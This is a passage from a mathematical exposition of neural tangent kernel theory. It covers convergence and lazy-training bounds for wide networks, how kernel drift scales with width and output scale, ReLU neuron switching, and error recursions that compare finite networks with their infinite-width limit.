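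If the weights left the ball, there would be a first time at which their distance from $\theta_0$ equaled $R$, because gradient flow moves them continuously. Until then they would be inside the ball, so the eigenvalue bound and the exponential decay would both hold, and the weights would have moved at most $R'$. This is a contradiction, because $R' < R$. The weights therefore never leave the ball, and all three bounds hold at all times.

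### A theorem for smooth models

Bartlett and colleagues give a general version for any model that depends smoothly on its weights, trained by gradient flow on squared error. Let $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest singular values of the initial Jacobian $J_0$, so that $s_{\min}^2$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $K_0$. Let $\Lambda$ be the Lipschitz constant of the Jacobian, the smallest number for which $\|J(\theta)-J(\theta')\|\le\Lambda\|\theta-\theta'\|$ always holds. If

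$$\Lambda\,\|r_0\|<\tfrac14\,s_{\min}^2,$$

then at every time $t\ge0$

$$L(\theta_t)\le L(\theta_0)\,e^{-s_{\min}^2t/(2n)},\qquad \|\theta_t-\theta_0\|\le\frac{2}{s_{\min}}\|r_0\|,\qquad \|\theta_t-\theta^{\text{lin}}_t\|\le\frac{180\,\Lambda s_{\max}^2}{s_{\min}^5}\|r_0\|^2 ,$$

where $\theta^{\text{lin}}_t$ are the weights of the linearised network, trained from the same start.

The proof uses the ball of radius $R=s_{\min}/(2\Lambda)$. Inside it the Jacobian differs from $J_0$ by at most $\Lambda R=s_{\min}/2$, so its smallest singular value is at least $s_{\min}/2$ and the smallest eigenvalue of $K_t$ is at least $s_{\min}^2/4$. The residual then satisfies

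$$\frac{d}{dt}\|r_t\|^2=-\frac2n\,r_t^{\top}K_tr_t\le-\frac{s_{\min}^2}{2n}\|r_t\|^2 ,$$

which gives the exponential decay of the loss.

To bound the distance, compare the speed of the weights, $\|\dot\theta_t\|=\|J_t^{\top}r_t\|/n$, with the speed at which the residual shrinks:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|r_t\|=-\frac{\|J_t^{\top}r_t\|^2}{n\|r_t\|}\le-\frac{s_{\min}}2\,\|\dot\theta_t\| .$$

Each unit of distance the weights travel therefore lowers the residual by at least $s_{\min}/2$. The residual starts at $\|r_0\|$ and cannot fall below zero, so the path is no longer than $2\|r_0\|/s_{\min}$. By the theorem's condition, this is less than the ball's radius, $s_{\min}/(2\Lambda)$, so the continuity argument applies. Integrating the exponential bound on the residual would give a bound on the distance that is larger by a factor of order $s_{\max}/s_{\min}$.

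It remains to compare the weights with those of the linearised network. Inside the ball the kernel drifts by at most

$$\|K_t-K_0\|\le\tfrac52\,s_{\max}\Lambda\,\|\theta_t-\theta_0\|\le\frac{5\,\Lambda s_{\max}}{s_{\min}}\|r_0\| .$$

The difference $e_t=r_t-r^{\text{lin}}_t$ between the two residuals starts at zero and obeys

$$\dot e_t=-\frac1nK_te_t-\frac1n(K_t-K_0)\,r^{\text{lin}}_t .$$

The first term shrinks the difference, while the second adds to it in proportion to the linearised residual. That residual decays exponentially, so the difference decays too. Both sets of weights therefore slow to a halt, and integrating the difference between their velocities over all time gives a finite total, which is the bound with the constant 180.

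In the condition $\Lambda\|r_0\|<s_{\min}^2/4$, the residual $\|r_0\|$ measures how much the outputs have to change, and $\Lambda$ measures how quickly the linear approximation becomes inaccurate as the weights move. The singular value is squared because a small $s_{\min}$ means both that the weights have to move further to fit the labels and that a smaller change in the Jacobian can make the kernel singular. The ratio $\Lambda\|r_0\|/s_{\min}^2$ does not depend on the units of the weights or outputs.

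The Jacobian of a deep network contains products of weights from different layers, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for all weights. But the continuity argument only needs one that holds near the initial weights. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proves that the kernel remains stable throughout training for deep networks with residual connections (links that let a signal skip a layer), and uses this to show that the training loss converges to zero.

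### Discrete steps

Gradient descent moves in discrete steps, so the weights may leave the ball without ever lying exactly on its boundary. The proof therefore uses induction instead of continuity. The following version has slightly different constants from the theorem for gradient flow. Suppose that $\Lambda\|r_0\|<s_{\min}^2/10$ and $\eta\le n/M^2$, where $M$ is the largest norm of the Jacobian in the ball. Since $M$ is at most $\tfrac32s_{\max}$, the condition on $\eta$ holds whenever $\eta\le4n/(9s_{\max}^2)$.

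Assume that the weights up to step $k$ lie in the ball and that the residual has not grown. Write $\Delta_k=\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k$. If the model were exactly linear, the next step would lower the residual by at least $\frac{s_{\min}}4\|\Delta_k\|$, as in the continuous case but with half the constant. Curvature adds back at most $\frac\Lambda2\|\Delta_k\|^2$. The step length is at most $\|r_0\|/s_{\min}$, so this error is at most $\frac{s_{\min}}{20}\|\Delta_k\|$. Hence

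$$\|r_{k+1}\|\le\|r_k\|-\frac{s_{\min}}5\|\Delta_k\| .$$

The steps so far have total length at most $5\|r_0\|/s_{\min}$, which is less than $s_{\min}/(2\Lambda)$. So $\theta_{k+1}$ is also in the ball, and the induction continues. Each step has length at least $\frac{\eta s_{\min}}{2n}\|r_k\|$, so each step multiplies the residual norm by at most $1-\eta s_{\min}^2/(10n)$.

As long as the learning rate stays within its limit, it does not affect how far the weights travel. A smaller learning rate makes the steps shorter and more numerous, and the bound on the length of the path stays the same.

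### How the condition depends on width

Take the two-layer network with a smooth activation, $|\sigma''|\le B$, and inputs of length at most one. The block of the Jacobian for example $i$ and neuron $j$ is $\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt m}b_j\sigma'(\langle w_j,x_i\rangle)x_i$. If $w_j$ moves by $\delta_j$, this block changes by at most $\frac{\alpha B}{\sqrt m}\|\delta_j\|$. Summing the squares over all neurons and examples gives

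$$\Lambda\le\alpha B\sqrt{\frac nm} .$$

This is the only factor in the condition that shrinks as the width grows. The singular values of $J_0$ approach fixed limits because $K_0$ approaches $K_\infty$, and the initial residual stays of order one. With $n$ and $d$ fixed, the left side of the condition therefore falls like $1/\sqrt m$ while the right side approaches a positive constant, so a wide enough network satisfies the condition.

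With the paired initialisation, $\|r_0\|=\|y\|$. Write $\lambda_{\min}$ for the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel at $\alpha=1$, and suppose that the random kernel retains at least half of it. The condition for gradient flow then holds once

$$\alpha^2m>\frac{64\,B^2n\|y\|^2}{\lambda_{\min}^2} .$$

Bartlett and colleagues carry out the same substitution for Gaussian inputs, keeping track of $n$ and $d$. At $\alpha=1$ their condition requires $md$ to exceed a constant multiple of $n^2$, whereas fitting the labels needs only $md\ge n$.

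The theorem bounds the distance that all the weights travel together, and this distance does not shrink with width. Each neuron's share of the gradient carries the prefactor $1/\sqrt m$, so integrating the decaying residual shows that no neuron moves by more than a constant times $1/\sqrt m$. In a wide network, a few neurons therefore cannot account for most of the total distance.

### Small movements and a finite change in output

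The output can still change by a finite amount because the neurons move in a coordinated way. To first order, the change in output at $x$ is

$$\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m b_j\,\sigma'(\langle w_j,x\rangle)\,\langle\delta_j,x\rangle .$$

The gradient contains the same sign $b_j$ and the same factor $\sigma'$, so when the output at a training input is too low, gradient descent increases the activity of neurons with $b_j=+1$ and reduces the activity of neurons with $b_j=-1$. Both changes raise the output, so the $m$ contributions of size $1/m$ add up instead of cancelling.

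Suppose that a ReLU network with 10,000 neurons and standard Gaussian weights has to raise its output on a single unit-length input by 1. About 5,000 neurons are active, and each needs to move by only 0.02 along the input direction. This changes $\langle w_j,x\rangle$ by about two per cent, since it typically has size 1 at the start. If the same neurons moved just as far but with random signs, the output would typically change by only 0.014.

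The tangent kernel averages products of $\sigma'$ over neurons. Each $\sigma'$ changes by at most about $1/\sqrt m$, so the average changes by at most that order. The network's output can change more because it sums coordinated first-order changes with a larger prefactor. The network can therefore fit its labels while its kernel stays nearly the same.

### Lazy training without width

Width makes $\Lambda\|r_0\|/s_{\min}^2$ small, but other changes to a model can do the same. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argued that laziness comes from a choice of scale, often an implicit one, rather than from the number of parameters. They compared two effects of one small gradient step, the relative fall in the loss and the relative change in the model's derivative. Training is lazy when the loss falls substantially before the derivative has changed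 much. For squared error this gives the criterion

$$\kappa=\frac{\|r_0\|\,\|D^2f(\theta_0)\|}{\|J_0\|^2}\ll1,$$

where $D^2f$ is the second derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights.

This criterion is like the condition in the theorem above, but uses the largest singular value of the Jacobian instead of the smallest. These singular values can differ greatly when the kernel's eigenvalues are spread out. When $\kappa$ is small, the model is nearly linear while it learns the fastest directions. The weights must move further to fit the slowest directions, and $\kappa$ does not measure that extra movement. Chizat and colleagues therefore prove one bound that uses only $\kappa$ and grows with the square of the number of steps, and another that is uniform in time but requires $s_{\min}>0$.

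Multiplying the model by $\alpha$ multiplies its first and second derivatives by $\alpha$. The numerator of $\kappa$ contains the second derivative and the denominator contains the square of the first, so $\kappa$ falls like $1/\alpha$ as long as the initial residual stays bounded. With a larger output scale, the weights can move less and still fit the same labels, and the model is closer to linear over a smaller movement.

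A model with one weight shows this. Let $f(w)=\alpha(w^2-1)$. Training starts at $w=1$, where the output is zero, and moves the output towards the label 3.

| | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Final weight | 2 | 1.0149 |
| Final weight of the linearised model | 2.5 | 1.0150 |
| Final kernel divided by initial kernel | 4 | 1.03 |
| Criterion $\kappa$ | 1.5 | 0.015 |

Both versions end with an output of 3. At $\alpha=100$ the weight hardly moves and the linearised model is almost exact, even though the model has only one parameter.

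Chizat and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with 20 neurons on 15 points in the plane. They used the paired initialisation and varied the standard deviation $\tau$ of the initial weights. When both layers are trained, doubling all the weights of a two-layer ReLU network multiplies its output by four, so a larger $\tau$ acts like a larger $\alpha$. With $\tau=0.1$, the neurons turned towards the three directions used to generate the labels. With $\tau=2$, the network fitted the labels just as well, but its neurons moved only slightly and did not line up with those directions. In a 100-dimensional version with 50 neurons, the error on new inputs rose with $\tau$ until it levelled off at the error of the linearised model.

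Raising $\alpha$ requires an initial output at or near zero. Otherwise the initial residual grows with $\alpha$ too, and $\kappa$ tends to a constant. The result of Bartlett and colleagues depends on $\alpha$ for the paired network but on $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ for the unpaired one. Raising $\alpha$ far above 1 therefore makes the paired network as lazy as desired, but increases $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ by at most a factor of two over its value at $\alpha=1$.

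The kernel is proportional to $\alpha^2$, so the largest stable learning rate falls as $1/\alpha^2$. Chizat and colleagues therefore divide the loss by $\alpha^2$, which keeps the speed of training in function space the same for every $\alpha$.

For a paired two-layer network with a smooth activation and fixed $n$ and $d$, the bounds depend on width and output scale as follows.

| Quantity | Order in $m$ and $\alpha$ |
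|---|---|
| Initial residual | $1$ |
| Singular values of the Jacobian | $\alpha$ |
| Lipschitz constant of the Jacobian | $\alpha/\sqrt m$ |
| Distance travelled by all weights together | $1/\alpha$ |
| Distance travelled by one neuron | $1/(\alpha\sqrt m)$ |
| Kernel drift relative to the initial kernel | at most $1/(\alpha\sqrt m)$ |
| Distance to the linearised weights | at most $1/(\alpha^2\sqrt m)$ |

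The condition for laziness involves only the product $\alpha\sqrt m$, so doubling $\alpha$ helps as much as quadrupling the width. Under mean-field scaling, $\alpha=\alpha_0/\sqrt m$, so the product stays at $\alpha_0$ at any width and the argument for laziness no longer applies. Chizat and colleagues find the same threshold for independent neurons with zero mean output, where the expected $\kappa$ tends to zero if the prefactor in front of the sum decays more slowly than $1/m$.

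A large output scale $\alpha$ makes a narrow network lazy, meaning that it stays close to its own linearisation, but does not bring it close to the infinite-width limit. The kernel in that linearisation is still a random matrix computed from few neurons, and its relative distance from $K_\infty$ depends on the width $m$, not on $\alpha$. When $md<n$, the kernel is not invertible for any $\alpha$.

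### Training with noise

In practice, training usually computes each gradient from a random subset of the examples, which adds noise. The noise can push the weights out of the ball, so the continuity argument cannot rule this out. In *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime*, Oberweis and Cayci (2025) bounded the probability of leaving for a continuous-time model of such training. Until the weights leave the ball, the expected loss decays exponentially, which limits the expected distance from $\theta_0$ to a multiple of $1/\alpha$. Markov's inequality uses the average of a non-negative quantity to bound the chance that it is large, so the weights leave the ball with probability of order at most $1/\alpha$.

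The proof relies on noise that fades as the loss approaches its minimum. This is realistic when the network can fit every example, because each example's gradient then vanishes at the minimum. With noise of constant strength, the weights would keep moving randomly even after the error reached zero.

Oberweis and Cayci simulated a tanh network of 600 neurons on 800 examples in 16 dimensions, with $\alpha$ equal to 1/8, 8, 32 and 256. The weights stayed closer to their initial values when $\alpha$ was larger. At $\alpha=1/8$ the kernel's smallest eigenvalue kept falling slowly and roughly exponentially, while at the larger values of $\alpha$ it seemed to level off above zero.

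### ReLU networks

The derivative of the ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so moving a weight vector slightly can change an entry of the Jacobian by a finite amount. The Jacobian is therefore not Lipschitz, and the theorem for smooth models does not apply. Du and colleagues handled this case by counting the neurons that can switch between active and inactive.

Suppose the inputs have unit length and every weight vector moves by at most $R$. Neuron $j$ can then switch between active and inactive on input $x_i$ only if it started within $R$ of the boundary, that is, if $|\langle w_j,x_i\rangle|\le R$ at step zero. If the initial weights are standard Gaussian, this has probability at most $2R/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.8R$. For $R = 0.01$, we expect that at most about 0.8 per cent of the neurons can switch on a given input.

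A kernel entry involves two inputs, and it changes by at most the fraction of neurons that switch on either of them. The expected change is therefore at most $4R/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Summing over all $n^2$ entries and applying Markov's inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|K-K_0\|\le\frac{4n^2R}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\delta} .$$

This holds for all weights in the allowed region at once, because the count includes every neuron that could switch, whether or not it does. Such uniformity is necessary because the trained weights depend on the initial ones, so an estimate for one fixed movement, chosen independently of the initial draw, would not cover them.

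To keep the drift below $\lambda_{\min}/4$, set $R=\sqrt{2\pi}\,\delta\lambda_{\min}/(16n^2)$. The kernel started with at least three quarters of $\lambda_{\min}$, so it keeps at least half. The residual then decays at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_{\min}t/(2n)}$, and integrating the gradient shows that each neuron moves by at most

$$R'=\frac{2\sqrt n\,\|r_0\|}{\sqrt m\,\lambda_{\min}} .$$

The published lemma has half this value because of an error in an exponent, which does not affect the order of the result. The radius $R$ does not depend on width, while $R'$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$, so $R'<R$ in a wide enough network and the continuity argument holds. Du and colleagues conclude that a width of order $n^6/(\lambda_{\min}^4\delta^3)$ is sufficient, regardless of the target loss. They contrast this with Li and Liang's earlier analysis of a related network, in which the required width grew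 as the target loss shrank.

For discrete steps, Du and colleagues divide the neurons into those that cannot switch on a given input and those that might. The output depends linearly on the weights of the first group during a step, so these neurons contribute the usual contraction. The others add a perturbation proportional to their number. Apart from constants, the result is

$$\|r_{k+1}\|^2\le\Big(1-\frac{\eta\lambda_{\min}}n+\frac{C\eta nR}\delta+\eta^2\Big)\|r_k\|^2 .$$

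With $R$ of order $\delta\lambda_{\min}/n^2$ and $\eta$ of order $\lambda_{\min}/n$, the last two terms cancel at most half of the contraction, and the induction continues. This learning rate is much smaller than necessary for stability, since the linearised network is stable for any learning rate below 2 when the inputs have unit length.

The sufficient width is also impractically large. For the earlier example of 100 unit-length inputs at 60-degree angles, with labels $\pm1$, zero initial output and $\delta=0.01$, the requirement $R'<R$ gives a width of about $10^{20}$. Much of this width comes from using Markov's inequality. The number of neurons near the boundary is a sum over many independent draws, so it stays close to its expectation, and each kernel entry changes by at most slightly more than $1.6R$. Using this bound instead reduces the width to about $10^{12}$. Du and colleagues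 chose the simplest inequalities to keep the proof short and expected better tools to improve the result.

They also measured the quantities in the proof, using 1,000 random points on the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions with random Gaussian labels. After 100 steps of gradient descent, wider networks had a smaller share of switched neurons and a smaller maximum distance between a weight vector and its starting point. Their loss also fell faster. These trends agree with the argument, though the networks were far narrower than it requires.

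### How much the kernel drifts

Carvalho, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Wide Neural Networks*, gave a bound on the kernel that holds at all times and for a broad class of smooth activations. They treat two-layer networks with one-dimensional inputs in which training changes the input weights, the output weights and the biases. The activation must not be a polynomial and must have bounded first and second derivatives. With high probability, for all times $t\ge0$ and all inputs $x,x'$ in an interval,

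$$|K_t(x,x')-K_\infty(x,x')|\le C\,\frac{(\log m)^{1/2+\epsilon}}{\sqrt m}+\frac{C\,n\max_i|r_{0,i}|}{\sqrt m\,\lambda_{\min}} ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is any positive number and $\lambda_{\min}$ is reduced slightly. The first term covers the random draw at initialisation and contains the only logarithm. The second covers movement during training. Earlier estimates for deep networks by Huang and Yau increase with training time, so they cannot follow the network to the end of training.

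The proof uses the set of non-negative times up to which the kernel has stayed within a small distance of $K_\infty$. This set contains zero, and it is closed because the kernel changes continuously. At any time in the set, the residual has decayed exponentially, which forces the kernel to be within half the allowed distance. The kernel then stays within the allowed distance for a little longer, so the set is also open. Because the set is non-empty, closed and open, it contains all non-negative times.

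Since the output weights are neither fixed nor bounded here, a neuron with large initial weights receives larger gradients and can move further than the others. Carvalho and colleagues show that no neuron's weights grow by more than a factor of $1 + O(1/\sqrt m)$. They also assume that the initial weights have finite third moments, because the kernel's rate of change involves products of three weights.

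The factor $1/\sqrt m$ is easiest to see when only the first layer is trained and $\alpha=1$. Differentiating the kernel along gradient flow gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}K_t(x,x')=-\frac{\langle x,x'\rangle}{n\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^n r_{t,i}\;\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m b_j\,q_j(x,x',x_i),$$

where $q_j$ combines first and second derivatives of the activation at neuron $j$ and is bounded. The average over neurons is therefore bounded as well, and the residual decays exponentially, so the total drift is at most of order $1/\sqrt m$.

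For a network with balanced signs, the actual drift is smaller. Half of the $b_j$ are $+1$ and half are $-1$, so the average over neurons nearly cancels at the start, and with the paired initialisation it is exactly zero. During training each neuron moves by about $1/\sqrt m$. If the activation's second derivative is also Lipschitz, this movement disturbs the cancellation by the same order, and the kernel drifts by about $1/m$, the rate Lee and colleagues reported. If the output weights instead come from a skewed distribution, with mean zero but a non-zero third moment, the average generally does not cancel, and the drift can be of order $1/\sqrt m$. Carvalho and colleagues' bound covers both cases.

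## From a small kernel change to a small error at every step

A wide network's kernel stays close to $K_\infty$ throughout training, but gradient descent applies the kernel at every step, so the small difference introduces a small error each time. On the training set, later steps shrink the earlier errors, which keeps thousands of them from adding up to a large one, but at a new input nothing shrinks the errors and they accumulate until training stops.

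### The exact recursion

Let $r_k$ be the finite network's residual and $s_k$ the residual of gradient descent with the limiting kernel, started from the same outputs. The limit obeys $s_{k+1}=(I-\frac\eta nK_\infty)s_k$. The finite network obeys an equation of the same form, without any approximation. To see this, average the Jacobian along the straight line from one set of weights to the next:

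$$\bar J_k=\int_0^1 J\big(\theta_k+u(\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k)\big)\,du .$$

The training outputs change by exactly $\bar J_k(\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k)$ in step $k$, and the step itself is $-\frac\eta nJ_k^{\top}r_k$. Hence

$$r_{k+1}=\Big(I-\frac\eta n\tilde K_k\Big)r_k,\qquad \tilde K_k=\bar J_kJ_k^{\top}.$$

Subtracting the two equations gives the recursion for the gap $e_k=r_k-s_k$:

$$e_{k+1}=\Big(I-\frac\eta nK_\infty\Big)e_k+\frac\eta n\big(K_\infty-\tilde K_k\big)r_k ,\qquad e_0=0.$$

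Each step shrinks the existing gap and adds a new error proportional to the current residual. *Understanding NTK Variance in Implicit Neural Representations* freezes the kernel at $K_0$, which removes the part of that new error that comes from training.

The matrix $\tilde K_k$ also includes the effect of the network's curvature within a step. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) keeps that effect separate, writing each step as the sum of a linear update with $K_0$, a correction for the kernel's change so far, and a Taylor remainder of order $\eta^2$. The two forms are equivalent because averaging the Jacobian turns the remainder into an additional kernel error of at most $\frac{\eta\Lambda}{2n}\|J_k\|^2\|r_k\|$, where $\Lambda$ is the Jacobian's Lipschitz constant.

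Let $\delta$ be the largest value of $\|\tilde K_k-K_\infty\|$ during training. It includes the random error of the initial kernel, the kernel's later movement and the effect of curvature. For a smooth activation and fixed data, each term is of order $1/\sqrt m$ or smaller. Replacing $K_\infty$ by $K_0$ throughout removes the initial error from $\delta$ and gives the gap between the network and its own linearisation.

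### Grönwall's inequality and contraction

Grönwall's inequality turns a bound on how fast a quantity can grow into a bound on its size. The simplest way to use it here is to ignore the shrinking and assume only that multiplication by $I-\frac\eta nK_\infty$ never lengthens a vector. Since $r_k=s_k+e_k$ and $\|s_k\|\le\|r_0\|$,

$$\|e_{k+1}\|\le\Big(1+\frac{\eta\delta}n\Big)\|e_k\|+\frac{\eta\delta}n\|r_0\|,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \|e_k\|\le\Big[\Big(1+\frac{\eta\delta}n\Big)^k-1\Big]\|r_0\| .$$

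This bound grows with $k$, at first linearly and then exponentially. It is useful for a fixed number of steps, but not for a network trained to convergence.

When $\lambda_{\min}$ is positive and the learning rate is small enough, multiplication by $I-\frac\eta nK_\infty$ shortens every vector to at most $q=1-\eta\lambda_{\min}/n$ times its length. An error injected at step $i$ has therefore shrunk by $q^{k-1-i}$ by step $k$. It was also small to begin with if the residual had already decayed to $q^i\|r_0\|$. Multiplying the two factors gives $q^{k-1}$ whatever the value of $i$, so the $k$ injected errors add up to

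$$\|e_k\|\le\frac{\eta\delta}n\,k\,q^{k-1}\|r_0\| .$$

The bound grows at first because of the factor $k$, then shrinks as the exponential takes over. It peaks near $k=n/(\eta\lambda_{\min})$, about when the slowest component of the residual has fallen by a factor of 2.718. For small step sizes, the peak height is about $\delta\|r_0\|/(2.718\,\lambda_{\min})$. The bound then falls to zero because the finite network and its limit both approach the same labels.

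The finite network's residual may in fact decay slightly more slowly than $q^k$, since its kernel can have a smaller smallest eigenvalue. The guaranteed factor is $q+\eta\delta/n$. Repeating the sum with this factor for the residual gives

$$\|e_k\|\le\Big[\Big(q+\frac{\eta\delta}n\Big)^k-q^k\Big]\|r_0\| .$$

Both arguments follow from this formula. Setting $\lambda_{\min}=0$ gives $q=1$ and recovers the Grönwall bound, while if $\delta<\lambda_{\min}$, the right-hand side goes to zero as $k$ grows. The bound cannot be improved without more information, because a finite kernel equal to $K_\infty-\delta I$ at every step attains it exactly when the initial residual lies along the slowest direction.

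### A worked example

As an example, let $\eta\lambda_{\min}/n=0.1$, $\delta/\lambda_{\min}=0.02$ and $\|r_0\|=1$, where we use 0.9 for both decay factors. Each step can then add an error of at most 0.002 times the current residual. The middle column below includes contraction but holds the residual at its initial size.

| Step | Grönwall, no contraction | Contraction alone | Contraction and decaying residual |
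|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| 10 | 0.0202 | 0.0130 | 0.0077 |
| 20 | 0.0408 | 0.0176 | 0.0054 |
| 50 | 0.1051 | 0.0199 | 0.0006 |
| 100 | 0.2212 | 0.0200 | 0.000006 |

The last column peaks at 0.0077, at steps 9 and 10. Using the slower factor of 0.902 for the finite network's residual gives a peak of 0.0078 and a value of 0.0000066 at step 100, so the simplification makes little difference. By step 1,000 the Grönwall bound is 6.4, more than six times the initial residual.

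The gap between the two training curves can grow in relative terms even as it vanishes in absolute terms. At step 10, the slowest component of the limit's residual has decayed to 0.35, and the gap is at most about 2 per cent of that. By step 100, the residual is only 0.00003, and the gap can be more than 20 per cent of it. On a logarithmic plot of the loss, the curves for the finite network and its limit can therefore separate while their outputs become indistinguishable.

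The bound also covers the worst-case direction of the residual. Suppose instead that the labels lie along an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue $\lambda$, and the kernel error leaks part of the residual into the slowest direction. The leaked error is at most about $\delta\|r_0\|/\lambda$, because the residual that feeds it decays quickly. Once there, the leaked error decays as slowly as any other error in that direction. In the earlier example of 100 inputs at 60-degree angles, the eigenvalues are 17 and 1/3, so labels along the leading direction would make the gap about 50 times smaller than $\delta\|r_0\|/\lambda_{\min}$.

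### When the smallest eigenvalue is too small to use

With many samples, $\lambda_{\min}$ can be smaller than $\delta$. Contraction then gives no guarantee, and the best bound this recursion can give grows with training time. In this setting, Zhou and colleagues show that gradient descent with two different kernels, run for $k$ steps on the same data, produces predictors that differ by at most a multiple of $(\eta k)^2$ times the largest difference between the kernels.

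We can derive the square with a short calculation. Suppose the kernels differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every pair of inputs and the labels lie between $-1$ and $1$. Each step adds a root-mean-square error of at most $\eta\varepsilon$ to the training outputs, so after $k$ steps their error is at most $\eta k\varepsilon$. The update at a new input uses the training residuals, so at step $k$ it has an error of order $\eta\cdot\eta k\varepsilon$. Summing over the steps gives a total error of order $(\eta k)^2\varepsilon$ at the new input.

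The same paper splits the gap between the network and the limiting kernel into three errors. The network differs from its Taylor expansion, evaluated at the network's own weights, by $(\eta k)^{3/2}/\sqrt m$. That expansion differs from gradient descent with the initial kernel by $(\eta k)^2/\sqrt m$, and replacing the initial kernel with $K_\infty$ adds an error of $(\eta k)^2\sqrt{d/m}$, apart from logarithms and factors that depend on depth. The weights move by less than $2\sqrt{\eta k}$. Without a positive $\lambda_{\min}$, the distance they travel has no fixed limit, but the falling loss still limits how fast they move.

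These bounds suit training that stops early. If $\eta k$ is of order $\sqrt n$, as in the standard case described earlier, training ends before contraction in the slowest directions would matter.

### New inputs

At an input $x$ outside the training set, write $h_k(x)$ for the finite network's output minus the limit's. Let $\tilde K_k(x,X)$ be the row of kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs, with the gradient at $x$ averaged along the step. Then

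$$h_{k+1}(x)=h_k(x)-\frac\eta nK_\infty(x,X)\,e_k+\frac\eta n\big[K_\infty(x,X)-\tilde K_k(x,X)\big]r_k .$$

*On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* starts from the continuous-time version of this comparison. Here, gradient descent has no label at $x$, so it cannot correct an error there. The gap $h_k(x)$ therefore carries over to the next step with a factor of exactly 1, and it equals the sum of the errors added at each step so far.

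The sum stays finite because both sources of error fade. Let $c_x$ be the length of the row $K_\infty(x,X)$ and $\delta_x$ the largest deviation of the finite network's row from it. Since $\sum_k kq^{k-1}=1/(1-q)^2$, the training-set bound gives, with the same simplification of the decay factors,

$$|h_k(x)|\le\Big(\frac{c_x\,\delta}{\lambda_{\min}^2}+\frac{\delta_x}{\lambda_{\min}}\Big)\|r_0\|\qquad\text{for all }k.$$

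One factor $1/\lambda_{\min}$ comes from the size of the training-set gap and another from how long that gap lasts. The same $1/\lambda_{\min}^2$ appears if one compares the final kernel predictors directly, without following training, because a change $\Delta$ in a matrix $K$ changes its inverse by about $-K^{-1}\Delta K^{-1}$.

In the worked example with $c_x=5\lambda_{\min}$ and $\delta_x=\delta$, the bound at the new input rises to 0.12 and stays there, whereas the training-set bound never exceeds 0.0077. At the end of training, a network can therefore match its limit almost perfectly on the training data and still differ from it on other inputs.

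The square is partly an artefact of bounding every step separately. Adding up the recursion for $e_k$ over the whole of training gives

$$\frac\eta n\sum_k K_\infty(x,X)\,e_k=K_\infty(x,X)K_\infty^{-1}\;\frac\eta n\sum_k(K_\infty-\tilde K_k)r_k ,$$

because $e_k$ starts and ends at zero. The sum on the right has length at most $\delta\|r_0\|/\lambda_{\min}$. A kernel is positive semidefinite on the training inputs and $x$ together, which forces the row $K_\infty(x,X)K_\infty^{-1}$ to have length at most $\sqrt{K_\infty(x,x)/\lambda_{\min}}$. The final gap therefore depends on $\lambda_{\min}^{-3/2}$ instead of $\lambda_{\min}^{-2}$.

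The example of 100 inputs at 60-degree angles shows how much this can matter if we add a new unit-length input at 60 degrees to all of them, which requires at least 101 dimensions. The first argument multiplies $\delta\|r_0\|/\lambda_{\min}$ by $c_x/\lambda_{\min}=5$, and the second multiplies it by 1.22. The row's actual length is 0.098, because the new input resembles all the training inputs equally, so its kernel row lies along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

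Carvalho and colleagues prove a bound of this type for their two-layer networks. With high probability, the output differs from the limiting kernel's by at most a constant times $(\log m)^{1/2+\epsilon}/\sqrt m$, at every training time and every input between $-1$ and $1$.

### The theorem of Lee and colleagues

The best-known result that holds for all steps comes from Lee and colleagues. Their Theorem 2.1 concerns fully connected networks of any fixed depth, with all hidden layers of width $m$ and an activation whose derivative is bounded and Lipschitz. It assumes that $\lambda_{\min}$ is positive. With the averaged loss used here, the learning rate must satisfy

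$$\eta<\frac{2n}{\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max}} .$$

Lee and colleagues sum the loss over examples, so their own threshold lacks the factor $n$. For any input $x$ of length at most one, with probability arbitrarily close to 1 over the initialisation, three quantities are then of order $1/\sqrt m$ as $m$ grows:

$$\sup_k|f_k(x)-f_k^{\text{lin}}(x)|,\qquad \sup_k\frac{\|\theta_k-\theta_0\|}{\sqrt m},\qquad \sup_k\|K_k-K_0\|_F .$$

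The bound on the outputs is the main result. The bound on the weights means only that the total distance they travel stays bounded as the network widens. The bound on the kernel uses the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), which is at least as large as the operator norm. All three bounds hold with one constant throughout training.

The proof first bounds the residual by an induction like the one for smooth models. It reserves a third of $\lambda_{\min}$ for the initial kernel's random error and another third for the kernel's movement, which leaves a contraction factor of $1-\eta\lambda_{\min}/(3n)$ per step. The proof applies the mean value theorem to all the training outputs at once, using the Jacobian at a single point between $\theta_k$ and $\theta_{k+1}$, but with several outputs such a point may not exist. Using the averaged Jacobian $\bar J_k$ instead fixes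 this and leaves the estimates unchanged.

Next, the proof compares the network with its linearisation. It factors out the exponential decay before applying Grönwall's inequality, so the result does not grow with time. If $\sigma$ is the largest kernel drift and $\lambda_0$ the smallest eigenvalue of $K_0$, the training-set gap at time $t=\eta k$ is at most of order

$$\frac{\sigma t}{n}\,e^{-(\lambda_0-\sigma)t/n}\,\|r_0\| ,$$

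which is the continuous-time counterpart of $\frac{\eta\delta}n kq^{k-1}\|r_0\|$. For a new input the proof integrates the two sources of error separately, as above. Lee and colleagues write out this part only for gradient flow and state that gradient descent works similarly. The recursion for $e_k$ supplies the discrete version.

### What the learning-rate threshold does

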